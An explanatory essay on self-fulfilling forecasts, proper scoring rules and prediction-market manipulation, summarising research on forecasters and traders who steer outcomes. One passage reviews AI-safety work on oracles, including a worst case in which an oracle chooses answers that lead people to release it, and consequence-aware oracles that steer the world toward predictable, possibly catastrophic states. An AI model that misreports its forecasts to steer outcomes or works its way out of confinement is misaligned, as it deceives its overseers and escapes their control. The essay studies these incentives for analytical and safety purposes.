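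Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no events, someone who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can use an exponential scoring rule to keep her inaccuracy below any chosen level. But such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. A small error lowers her expected score in proportion to G″, which grows as e^(Kp). With K = 50, the penalty for the same small error is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Cutting the inaccuracy by another factor of ten requires K = 500, which raises that ratio to about 10³⁶.

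A newspaper could hardly pay a forecaster millions of dollars for careful forecasts of probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for careful forecasts near one half. The researchers expect a similar problem with an AI model, which might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. They prove that every proper scoring rule that guarantees high accuracy for all reaction functions with a given maximum slope creates such uneven incentives. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and it remains even if one ignores probabilities near 0 and 1.

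With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the worst-case error under any rule is at least proportional to that influence. Suppose the bank may suffer a run, find a buyer or carry on. Announcing that a buyer is likely might calm depositors, so a forecaster who gains from a lower chance of a run has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a sale. The rule would have to penalize errors about the sale heavily enough to outweigh this gain, and do the same for every other trade-off between outcomes.

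We can see why this is impossible by picturing G as a surface over the triangle of possible forecasts. The penalty for a small error along a contour line depends on how steep the surface is and how tightly the line bends. To keep the error below ε, every contour would have to bend about as tightly as a circle of radius ε/L, but contours far from the lowest point of the surface cannot all be that small.

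The founding paper, "Performative Prediction", proposes a different remedy, adding a penalty to the loss to bring the optimal and stable models closer together. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

### When several forecasts would come true

Even a rule that made the forecaster perfectly honest could leave her with a choice. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the reaction function is

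f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of any of these is correct once it is made. Confidence in the bank and alarm about it are both self-fulfilling. The expected squared error of a correct forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. The 10% and 90% forecasts therefore have the same expected quadratic score, better than that of the 60% forecast, even though one means to depositors that the bank will probably survive and the other that it will probably fail.

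The middle forecast never has the highest expected score under a strictly proper rule, because a curve that bends upward is always lower at a middle point than at one of the two ends. Which end is higher depends on the rule. The exponential G rises with p, so it gives the 0.9 forecast a higher expected score than the 0.1 forecast. Its mirror image, with p replaced by 1 − p, does the reverse. The newspaper could choose the second rule because it doesn't want a run, but it would then be using the scoring rule to choose the outcome, and it would need to know in advance which outcome was good.

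In this case, a forecaster under the quadratic score who doesn't have to be honest does best by reporting 1, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and her expected loss 0.054. Her best report at the low end is about 0.03, with an expected loss of about 0.078. The score itself doesn't favor the safe forecast. The high report has the lower expected loss only because of how depositors happen to respond near the two ends, and if those responses were swapped, she would do best to reassure depositors with a low forecast.

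Scoring forecasts for accuracy can also penalize a useful one. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a projection from the summer of 2014 that Ebola cases might reach 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. Commentators later credited the projection with helping to trigger the international response. It turned out far too high, and would have scored very badly as an ordinary forecast of the number of cases.

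### How AI safety researchers came to the problem

Writers on AI oracles worried about the influence of predictions before anyone had worked out what scoring rules reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and it would then receive the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward would give that answer to every question.

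In this model, the danger comes from the reward for escaping, so it would exist even if forecasts were never self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. In their experiment, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. They conclude that when people read an oracle's answers, the worst questions to ask it are those where it can make an unlikely answer likely by giving it.

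In the company example, the forecaster can influence the outcome but has no reason to misreport. Like the forecast of a trip's duration, the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 has no error to reduce.

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a system built to predict as accurately as possible. Some of the dangers it describes involve self-fulfilling forecasts, such as stocks that rise because the system says they will. Others involve making the world easier to predict. The protagonist keeps thinking of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, a future in which the system would have a low prediction error because the same thing always happens.

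The story also includes the opposite worry, that someone in a prediction market can bet on an unlikely event and then cause it, making the world less predictable. A forecaster who must report on everything has a different incentive, because she earns the most when little is uncertain.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), a post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, treats these worries as a question about how a trained system generalizes. It calls an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing them, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. Records of past events contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction changed the result, so both kinds of oracle can fit the training data equally well. Their predictions differ only once people start to act on them. If several predictions would come true, a consequence-aware oracle could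 pick the one that leaves the least uncertainty. Hudson and Treutlein fear that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

That last step is speculative because it assumes an oracle with enormous influence, far more than one with a modest effect on bank runs. The theorems of Oesterheld's group apply at any level of influence and correct the earlier picture in two respects.

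Earlier discussions mostly asked which self-fulfilling prophecy an oracle would choose. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no previous work on whether it would have a reason to make one at all. Usually it wouldn't, because the forecast that scores best is almost never self-fulfilling. Asking only questions with a single self-consistent answer, and checking that this answer is harmless, would therefore not ensure safety. An oracle that maximizes its score would give a different answer, as the forecaster does when she announces 1 instead of 0.60. Hudson and Treutlein had already warned that attempts to make the world more predictable could be dangerous even if they did not end in a self-fulfilling forecast.

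A forecaster gains from a more predictable event under the Brier or logarithmic score, but not under all proper scoring rules. Every strictly proper rule does, however, give some correct forecasts a higher expected score than others. In the bank example, if forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 would both come true, the exponential rule gives a higher expected score for 0.6, although a run is then much harder to predict. Under that rule, the forecaster wants a run to be more likely, whether or not that makes it more predictable.

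All of this assumes a forecaster who knows the reaction function and chooses her report to maximize her expected score. The theorems give no reason to think a particular training method would produce such a forecaster, and they don't show that a forecaster without this aim would be harmless.

### Arbitrary predictions that became more accurate

A prediction can become more accurate by changing behavior, even if the predictor has no aims. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory. Participants may take both Box A and Box B or only Box B, and are told that an AI system has already predicted their choice. Box A always holds 1 dollar. Box B holds 3 dollars if the system predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both.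 Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields 1 dollar more.

There was no actual prediction. In one of the four studies, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had supposedly predicted and what they had earned. 100 of them were always told that it had predicted they would take only Box B, and the other 101 were always told that it had predicted they would take both boxes. The overall share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. All of the improvement came from the group told they would take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group still took Box B alone, while the share in the other group stayed about the same.

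Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. The change over the five rounds may have a simpler explanation. Participants in the group that switched found Box B empty every time, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing that round. They could have learned to take both boxes without thinking about the AI's ability to predict. In the other group, anyone who took only Box B received 3 dollars each time and had less reason to try something else.

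The single-round studies are better evidence that people respond to being predicted, because participants chose before they saw any prediction or payment. In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and about 15% with a random generator. Nobody told the participants that the AI was accurate, but those in the second study estimated on average that it would be right about 62% of the time.

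The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, 303 people read similarly structured stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance task. They passed up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

In the first study, the AI always predicted that people would take only Box B, and it was correct for 41% of them. The same prediction would have been correct for only 26% of the people facing the wheel. The AI's influence improved its accuracy only because its fixed prediction happened to match the direction in which people's choices shifted. If it had always predicted that they would take both boxes, the same shift would have made it less accurate.

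Someone who later compared the accuracy of the two fixed predictors from the five-round study would see none of this. In the last round, the predictor that always predicted both boxes was right about 69% of the time, and the other was right about half the time. The first looks clearly better on accuracy alone, but in every round it left its participants 3 dollars poorer than the other would have, whatever they chose.

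## A scored forecast as a market position

The newspaper's forecaster owns no contracts on the bank run, but her pay depends on whether it happens, so she has a position just as a trader does. Counted so that higher is better, her Brier score for a report p is −(1 − p)² if the run happens and −p² if it doesn't. The first amount minus the second is

−(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1.

Reporting p is therefore like holding 2p − 1 event contracts. A report of 0.60 gives her a position of 0.2 contracts, and a report of 0.30 gives her −0.4, as if she had sold 0.4 contracts. If she reports 0.50, she earns the same whatever happens to the bank.

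Her expected score is −p² + (2p − 1)f(p), which is a fixed charge of p² plus 2p − 1 contracts worth f(p) each. As before, its derivative is the sum of an accuracy term, 2(f(p) − p), and an influence term, (2p − 1)f′(p), which is her position multiplied by the influence of her forecast. With the reaction function f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, her best report is 0.675, and the run then has probability 0.6225. The accuracy term is 2 × (0.6225 − 0.675) = −0.105 and the influence term is 0.35 × 0.3 = +0.105. They cancel, so she would gain nothing by slightly raising or lowering her report.

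The same multiplication works for large changes, because the expected score of a given report is linear in the event's probability. We can use it to quantify the division that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make between learning and steering. If the forecaster switches from 0.60 to 0.675, the new report fits the old probability of 0.60 worse, which lowers her expected score by 0.005625. The switch also makes the run 2.25 percentage points more likely, which raises her expected score by 0.35 × 0.0225 = 0.007875. The gain from steering exceeds the loss from learning, so her expected score rises by 0.00225.

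### Buying past the fair price

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that someone facing a proper scoring rule for a single event is in effect choosing how much to buy from a schedule of offers at different prices. He says people have long known of this link between scoring rules and trading, and credits the statistician Leonard Savage with observing it in 1971.

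Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 is a position of −1, as if the forecaster had sold one contract. As she raises her forecast from 0 to p, she buys 0.02 contracts for each one-cent step in price, and ends with a position of 2p − 1 contracts.

If she thinks the run has probability 0.60 and can't affect it, she buys every contract offered below 60 cents and no more, so her report is honest. If depositors respond to her report, she has a reason to keep buying, because although the next contract at 60 cents is worth only what it costs, buying it raises the value of the 0.2 contracts she already holds. She stops at 67.5 cents, where the loss on each new purchase cancels the gain on her existing holding.

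### The position under other scoring rules

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, apart from some irregular ones with infinite scores, has the form

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,

S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not,

where G(p) is again the expected score of a correct forecast. They call this the Savage representation. Part of it is older, since *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy in 1956.

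Subtracting the second line from the first leaves G′(p), so the forecaster's position is the slope of G at her report. The general influence term, G′(p)f′(p), is therefore again position times influence. The subtraction and the reading of G′(p) as a number of contracts build further on Gneiting and Raftery's formulas and are not results from their paper.

Under the logarithmic score, the position is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0.41 at a report of 0.60 and 4.6 at 0.99, compared with a Brier position of 0.98 at 0.99. A nearly certain forecaster has far more at stake under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. She still misreports less, because the penalty for a small error rises faster than her position as p approaches 1.

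The exponential rule, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, gives the forecaster a position of G′(p) = e^(Kp). This is positive at every report, so a forecaster paid by the rule always prefers a run to be more likely. Strict propriety requires G′ to increase with p, so under any strictly proper rule the position is zero for at most one report.

The scale of the payments doesn't affect her best report. For example, Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score adds the squared error for "no run" to the squared error for "run", which doubles both the position, to 4p − 2, and the accuracy term.

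### Paying for changes in the price

An ordinary betting market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same event. A scoring rule works with one person, but it doesn't combine the opinions of several. Hanson's market scoring rule is meant to work with one person and also combine the opinions of several. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* presents it partly as a solution for markets with too few traders.

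Under this rule, the current report r serves as the market price. Anyone may replace it with a new report p. When the event is settled, that trader receives the score of p and pays the previous reporter the score of r. The trader's profit is therefore S(p, y) − S(r, y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The payments between successive traders cancel, so the sponsor of the market pays only the difference between the scores of the last report and the first. Suppose the newspaper runs such a market on the bank, multiplies the Brier score by 10,000 dollars and opens at a price of 0.50. The newspaper can lose at most 2,500 dollars, however many people trade.

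Hanson shows that each tiny change in the report is a fair bet at the current price, in contracts that pay 1 dollar if the event happens. Under the unscaled Brier score, someone who moves the price from r to p buys 2(p − r) contracts at an average price of (p + r)/2. If p is below r, she sells. Her position is 2(p − r) instead of 2p − 1 because she pays out the old report's score, which subtracts the old reporter's position of 2r − 1.

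Hanson takes a trader's beliefs as given. If the final price affects depositors, her belief at the price p is f(p), and her expected profit changes with p at the rate

2(f(p) − p) + 2(p − r)f′(p).

A trader who holds no contracts and finds the price at 0.60 gains nothing by moving it. The accuracy term is zero because 0.60 is the fixed point, and the influence term is zero because she has no position. The scored forecaster wouldn't stay at 0.60, because her report gives her a position even if someone else has made the same forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, similarly subtracts rival forecasters' scores from one another to cancel the gain from shifting an outcome.

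If a trader finds the price at 0.50 and hers will be the final price, she moves it to 0.675. With the newspaper's payments, she buys 3,500 contracts at an average of 58.75 cents. Each is then worth 62.25 cents, so she expects to make $122.50. If she stopped at 0.60, she would buy 2,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents and expect to make $100. She therefore expects to make $22.50 more by moving the price past 0.60, which makes the final price less accurate.

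The trader ends at the same 0.675 as the scored forecaster because the market opened at 0.5, and a report of 0.5 gets the same score whatever the outcome. From any other opening price, her best final price is different. If the market opens at 0.70, she sells until the price reaches 0.525, because a seller gains from making the run less likely.

When reports can affect the event, subtracting an earlier report's score changes a trader's incentive, because the new report changes the expected score of the old one. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that the subtraction makes no difference to how traders behave, which is true if reports can't affect the event.

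The price of 0.675 also depends on nobody trading afterwards. A second trader who believes she is the last would move it to 0.544, and a third with the same belief would move it to 0.642. Each overshoots the fixed point of 0.60 by three quarters of the previous distance, so the price converges to it. If the first trader knows that exactly one trader will follow her, she moves the price from 0.50 to only 0.584, and the second moves it to 0.612. The first trader has less influence on the final price when another trade will follow, and the second takes a smaller position because she starts closer to the fixed point.

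### Markets with many small traders

A trader with little effect on the price has little reason to distort it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this in a model where all traders report at once. Trader n supplies a share w_n of the market's capital, and the market's forecast p̂ is the average of the traders' reports p_n, weighted by these shares. The event then occurs with probability f(p̂), and a strictly proper scoring rule determines each trader's payment for her own report.

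If trader n raises her report slightly, the market's forecast rises by only w_n times as much. Her influence term therefore shrinks by the factor w_n, while her accuracy term stays the same size. Under the Brier score, her best report satisfies

p_n − f(p̂) = w_n f′(p̂)(p_n − 1/2).

In the bank example with equal traders, the effect is quick.

| Number of traders | Each trader's report | Resulting probability of a run |
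|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6750 | 0.6225 |
| 2 | 0.6273 | 0.6082 |
| 10 | 0.6045 | 0.6013 |
| 100 | 0.6004 | 0.6001 |

When depositors respond more strongly, it takes more traders to get close to the fixed point. With the reaction function 0.12 + 0.8p, a lone forecaster announces that a run is certain, ten equal traders each report 0.667, and a hundred each report 0.604.

For any number of outcomes, all the reports, the market forecast and the resulting probability are arbitrarily close together when every trader's share is small enough, provided that f doesn't change too abruptly and the scoring rule penalizes small errors heavily enough.

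This requires every trader to be small. Suppose one trader has half the capital in the bank market and thousands of tiny traders share the other half. The large trader reports 0.622, and the market forecast is 0.613. The run then has probability 0.604, which is what the tiny traders report. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the market forecast can therefore be worse than individual forecasts within it. They add that a reader could not safely switch to the small traders' reports, because if everyone did, the event would no longer respond to the market average and the model would not apply.

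The theorem describes equilibria, in which each trader's report is best given everyone else's, and it assumes that everyone knows the reaction function. Oesterheld and colleagues don't investigate whether such equilibria always exist. Having many traders also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast the market reaches. If forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be self-fulfilling, a market of small traders could settle near any of the three, since no single trader could move it away.

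### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) addresses the same question of size for firms that run predictive algorithms. Its main example is a video platform that predicts which channels will earn it money. The platform can raise its profit by predicting viewers' choices better, or by using its recommendations to make viewers more predictable and lucrative.

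A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in the people it deals with. To calculate it, one takes each possible action of the firm, compares each person's data with what they would have been under that action, and averages the distance between the two. Performative power is the highest such average. In symbols,

P = sup over actions a of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))],

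where the sum runs over the people u in the population U, z(u) is a person's current data and z_a(u) is her data if the firm takes action a.

We can measure distance for the newspaper by the change in the probability of a run. If the newspaper currently announces 0.60, it could lower the probability of a run by 0.18 by announcing 0, or raise it by 0.12 by announcing 1. Its performative power is the larger change, 0.18. Like the slope of the reaction function, this number doesn't depend on how the newspaper pays its forecaster.

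Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering. If a firm fits its model to existing data and ignores the model's effects, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, where P is the firm's performative power and L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. They compare a firm with very low power to a price-taker in economics, a firm too small to affect the market price. For the newspaper, L is 1 and the bound is 0.72, while the actual gain from moving from 0.60 to 0.675 is 0.00225. The bound is far too loose to estimate the incentive to steer in a case like this, but it goes to zero as performative power does.

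In a theoretical market where each person picks one of several firms at random and all the firms have the same loss function, each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows. If all the firms use the same model in equilibrium, that model approaches one that would be performatively stable for a monopolist as their number grows. If the firms collude, their power adds up and they choose a performatively optimal model, as a monopolist would.

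The bank market works in much the same way. When ten equal traders act separately, each reports 0.6045 and has an expected loss of 0.2397. If they all agree to report 0.675, each trader's expected loss falls to 0.2378. But the agreement is fragile, because any one trader could do better by reporting about 0.625 while the others kept to it.

In another model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms are enough to eliminate performative power. The firms offer identical services, and each sets a threshold that customers can meet by changing their own features at a cost. Customers go to whichever firm treats them better, so competition pushes both thresholds down to the lowest level at which a firm doesn't lose money. If either firm then required more, its customers would leave. Traders in a single market don't compete this way, because they all share one price. Depositors who watch that price can't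 escape a large trader's influence by choosing a different trader.

Measuring such power doesn't require a full model of the market. Since performative power is the largest effect of any available action, the measured effect of one action is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues propose using studies of how much more often people choose an item when a platform displays it first instead of second. One could similarly measure how many depositors withdraw money after a market price rises, but bad news about the bank also raises prices, so the news's effect on withdrawals would have to be separated from the price's.

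### Where traders and forecasters differ

A scored forecaster's report determines her position, and if she reports a probability of one half, she has none. A trader with the same belief can hold 20,000 contracts or have sold 20,000. The trader may even buy contracts because she plans to change the event, rather than because she thinks the price is wrong.

Contracts she already holds can also make her distort an accurate price. Suppose the price in the newspaper's market is 0.60 and she holds 1,000 contracts. Her best move is to buy 750 more, which raises the price to 0.6375. She pays slightly more than the new contracts are worth and loses $5.63 on them, but the higher price makes the run 1.125 percentage points more likely, which adds $11.25 to the value of her original 1,000. With a large enough holding elsewhere, she would accept a much larger loss in the market whose price people watch.

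In the forecasting model, the forecaster can influence the outcome only through her report. A trader can also withdraw her own deposits, spread a rumor or lend the bank money. The benefit of such an action is her position times the resulting change in probability, which she compares with the action's cost. Her incentive to act has no accuracy term, because she can act without announcing a wrong probability. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work by Shi and co-authors (2009) and Oka and co-authors (2014) on people who manipulate the world after making a prediction. A scored forecaster who could do this might first make the event more certain and then report its new probability honestly.

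The small-trader theorem covers only influence that works through the market forecast. An investor with a thousandth of the capital in a market has almost no effect on its price. But if depositors listen to her, she could start a bank run by giving an interview, however small her share of the market.

Her counterparties may anticipate this. Suppose a run has probability 0.60 and everyone knows that she can raise it to 0.65. Sellers will then charge her 65 cents per contract instead of 60. At that price, she breaks even on average if she raises the probability and loses an average of 5 cents per contract if she doesn't. The higher price removes her profit, but she still has an incentive to act once she holds the contracts. If acting costs her anything, she does better not to buy, so her counterparties' foresight can prevent the manipulation by preventing the trade.

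This protection works only if sellers can recognize her. If a seller thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a buyer can raise the probability to 0.65, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.60, he breaks even at 60.5 cents. She then makes 4.5 cents per contract on average. A market scoring rule offers even less protection because its prices follow a fixed formula. Hanson's market maker raises the price as people buy, to allow for the chance that they know something, but the formula doesn't account for who is buying or what she could do to the bank.

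A trader also profits from surprising outcomes, whereas a forecaster under the Brier score scores better when outcomes are predictable. With 1,000 dollars, a trader can buy 20,000 contracts at 5 cents each or 1,250 at 80 cents. The table shows what she gains if the event becomes ten percentage points more likely, and how the same change affects a forecaster whose report equals the price.

| Price or forecast | Contracts for 1,000 dollars | Trader's gain from a ten-point rise | Change in forecaster's expected score |
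|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 2,000 dollars | −0.09 |
| 0.80 | 1,250 | 125 dollars | +0.06 |

At a price of 5 cents, the forecaster and the trader have opposite incentives. The forecaster has said that the event is unlikely and wants to keep it unlikely, while the trader gains from making it happen. The trader could bet against the event, but at 95 cents each, 1,000 dollars buys only about 1,053 contracts that pay if it doesn't happen. Even if she made the event impossible, she would gain only about 53 dollars.

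The difference between the two rows is smaller where large purchases move the price. In the newspaper's market, if the price starts at 5 cents, 1,000 dollars buys about 5,400 contracts and raises the price to 32 cents. If it starts at 80 cents, 1,000 dollars buys about 1,200 contracts. The ten-point rise is worth 540 dollars in the first case and 120 dollars in the second, a ratio of about 4.5 instead of 16. A ten-point rise may also be harder to bring about when an event is unlikely, so a low price doesn't by itself make manipulation profitable.

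The trader prefers surprising outcomes because of the price she starts with. Suppose someone can decide whether the bank suffers a run. As a forecaster under the Brier score, she gets a perfect score with either outcome, provided she predicts the one she chooses with certainty. As a trader in the newspaper's market who finds the price at 0.05, she earns $9,025 if she moves the price to 1 and causes the run, but only $25 if she moves it to 0 and prevents the run.

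## Traders who change the event they bet on

A trader who owns contracts that pay if a run occurs can raise their price by buying more of them, which economists call price manipulation. She can also change what the contracts pay by starting a run. This is outcome manipulation, which also includes changing the price or record used to settle a contract.

Price manipulation rarely makes money by itself unless people act on the price, as depositors do in the newspaper's market. The manipulator pays more than the contracts are worth, and other traders can profit by selling to her. She usually has another goal. Some politicians, for example, have bet on themselves to look like winners.

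Other traders don't always fully correct a manipulated price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, a platform whose users bet partly for charity and partly for prestige. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. Later traders undid part of the change, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market in which a rich bettor with a biased view moved the price only temporarily, though the effect lasted longer when other bettors followed the price. A manipulator may even make the price more accurate, because if nobody knows which price she wants, her trades can make it more profitable for others to become informed, as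 Hanson and Oprea (2009) show in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*.

Other traders have an incentive to correct a manipulated price, but not a manipulated outcome. If a trader pushes the price of a run contract from 60 to 65 cents while the probability of a run stays at 0.60, others can expect to profit by selling. But if she raises the probability itself to 0.65, then 65 cents is the right price, and nobody can expect to profit by trading against it.

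A trader can change what a contract pays by influencing the event, for example by persuading depositors to withdraw their money from a bank. If the contract pays according to the price of bitcoin, she can buy or sell bitcoin. Or she can interfere with the person or instrument that records the event.

In 1992 the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale divided stock manipulation into three types. Action-based manipulation changes what a company is worth, information-based manipulation relies on false news, and trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. Causing a bank run to win a bet is action-based. Buying bitcoin to win a bet on bitcoin falls between trade-based and action-based, because the manipulator only trades, but her trades change what the contract is worth. Heating a thermometer to win a bet on the weather doesn't fit any of the three types well.

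### Betting on one's own project

Companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Google have run internal markets on questions like whether a project will finish on time. The employees who know most about a project can often speed it up or delay it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of this problem.

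In their model, every trader can affect the project, and everyone knows it. Traders disagree about its chances, are risk-averse and take the market price as given. Each chooses a position and an amount of manipulation m, positive for help and negative for sabotage, which shifts the log odds of success, log(q/(1 − q)), by m. The cost of manipulation rises at an increasing rate in either direction, but the first small effort costs almost nothing. A trader therefore helps the project whenever she has bet on success and harms it whenever she has bet on failure, however small her position.

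Their condition for the best amount of manipulation simplifies to

c′(m) = (π − p)/A,

where c′(m) is the cost of a little more manipulation, π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the price and A measures her aversion to risk. She manipulates more if she disagrees strongly with the market or doesn't mind risk, since in both cases she takes a larger position.

Suppose two traders are equally risk-averse, the price is 0.30, and the optimist thinks the project has a 0.50 probability of success. For the market to balance, the pessimist must think the probability is 0.155. The right-hand side is then proportional to 0.20 for the optimist and −0.145 for the pessimist. If costs are quadratic, their efforts are in the same proportion, so more than four fifths of the total effort cancels out. The remainder makes the project slightly more likely to succeed.

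Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two such traders, their combined effort always raises the chance of success when the price is below one half and lowers it when the price is above. The same shift in log odds changes a probability most near even odds, so the trader whose belief is closer to one half expects her effort to have more effect. Together they push the project toward even odds, whereas a forecaster under the Brier score wants to push it away from them.

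The price in this model reflects the manipulation, so it can be a good forecast of the manipulated project's outcome. But a manager who opened the market only to learn about the project will also have changed its chances of success and paid employees to work against each other.

### When the traders decide the outcome

Sometimes the people who bet on an outcome also decide it, as when members of a committee bet on its vote. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a private opinion. Alice trades first in a market scoring rule that opens at 0.50, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his true opinion.

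Suppose the market pays the same as the newspaper's, 10,000 dollars times the Brier score. Alice raises the price to 0.75 and then votes 1, because she holds contracts that pay more if she does. If Bob also votes 1, the contract pays 1 dollar, and he earns 10,000 × 0.25² = 625 dollars by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the contract pays 50 cents, and he earns the same 625 dollars by moving the price back to 0.50. He would earn more by voting with Alice if the price were between 0.50 and 0.75, and by voting against her if it were above 0.75.

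Alice therefore does best to stop at 0.75, the highest price at which Bob still has no reason to oppose her. She earns 1,875 dollars and he earns 625, for a total of 2,500 dollars, the most the newspaper can lose. Chakraborty and Das call this a collusive equilibrium, although Alice and Bob don't need to communicate to reach it.

Alice prefers this plan unless Bob is very unlikely to trade. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that his true opinion is 1, she abandons the plan only when he is more than about 95% likely to stay out of the market. She then moves the price to her honest estimate of the average vote, which is 0.86 if he is 96% likely to stay out.

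Whenever Bob trades, the final price equals the outcome exactly, but his vote no longer depends on his opinion. The result is therefore poor evidence on the question the committee was supposed to settle, and checking the market's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked which payment rules never reward harmful acts. In their model, a principal who cares about an outcome pays agents to forecast it, and the agents can secretly change its probability. A rule is principal-aligned if no agent can raise her expected pay by doing something that makes the principal worse off.

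A newspaper that wants to avoid a bank run must therefore ensure that no forecaster ever has a positive position. The Brier score doesn't ensure this, because a forecaster who reports a probability p of a run has a position of 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. The newspaper could fix this by paying her an extra 1 unit if there is no run. Her position would then be 2p − 2, which is never positive. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she would still report honestly if she couldn't affect the outcome.

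An aligned rule is expensive because every forecaster needs her own bonus. Shi and co-authors show that with n forecasters, an aligned rule must in the worst case pay about n times as much as a rule without this protection. An ordinary betting market can't be aligned, because whenever one trader gains if a run doesn't happen, another gains if it does.

### Trading the asset that settles the contract

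People with no special access to an event may still be tempted to influence it when the contract is on a financial price. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi showed in 1992 how this works for contracts that settle in cash. A trader buys the contract, then buys the underlying asset just before settlement to raise the price that determines her payment. She profits when her gain on the contract exceeds her loss on the asset.

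For example, suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay 1 dollar if bitcoin ends the period higher than it began. If she can raise the chance of that from 50% to 70%, she expects to gain 2,000 dollars. If she does so by buying a million dollars' worth of bitcoin and then selling it for 0.03% less, she loses 300 dollars on the bitcoin. With only 1,000 contracts, she would expect to gain 200 dollars, which wouldn't cover that loss. The purchase also wouldn't be worth making if bitcoin were already far above or below its starting price, since it couldn't change which side wins.

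Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) model such contracts in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. A manipulator who knows nothing about the asset's true value buys a contract. One ordinary order then arrives in the asset market, and she decides whether to buy the asset before settlement. She buys only if that order lowered the price, because if it raised the price, her contract will probably pay anyway.

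Market makers in the asset, who offer to buy and sell it at posted prices, can't tell a manipulator's order from one placed by someone with real information. The more often they expect a manipulator, the less they raise their price after a late purchase. She therefore manipulates only some of the time, so that her purchases still move the price.

Ordinary buyers of the contract lose because the market makers also give less weight to late purchases by people who aren't manipulating anything. After an early fall, a genuine recovery therefore raises the price too little. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the contract still costs 50 cents but now pays only 47% of the time. The asset becomes cheaper to trade, but its closing price is a less accurate measure of its value. In Kumar and Seppi's model, as Dai and colleagues describe it, uninformed contract traders also lose, but prices remain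 just as informative.

The model also predicts that manipulation is less profitable when more orders arrive before settlement. The manipulator can change the result only when the earlier purchases and sales nearly balance, which is rare over a long period.

### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

On February 12, 2026, the betting platform Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as at the start. A new contract begins every five minutes. Until August, the outcome depended on a single price reading at the start and another at the end, both from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, so researchers can calculate each wallet's profit, though they don't know who owns it.

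Dai and colleagues looked for manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by volume. Binance's price differed from Chainlink's by about 0.025% and ended on the winning side about 85% of the time.

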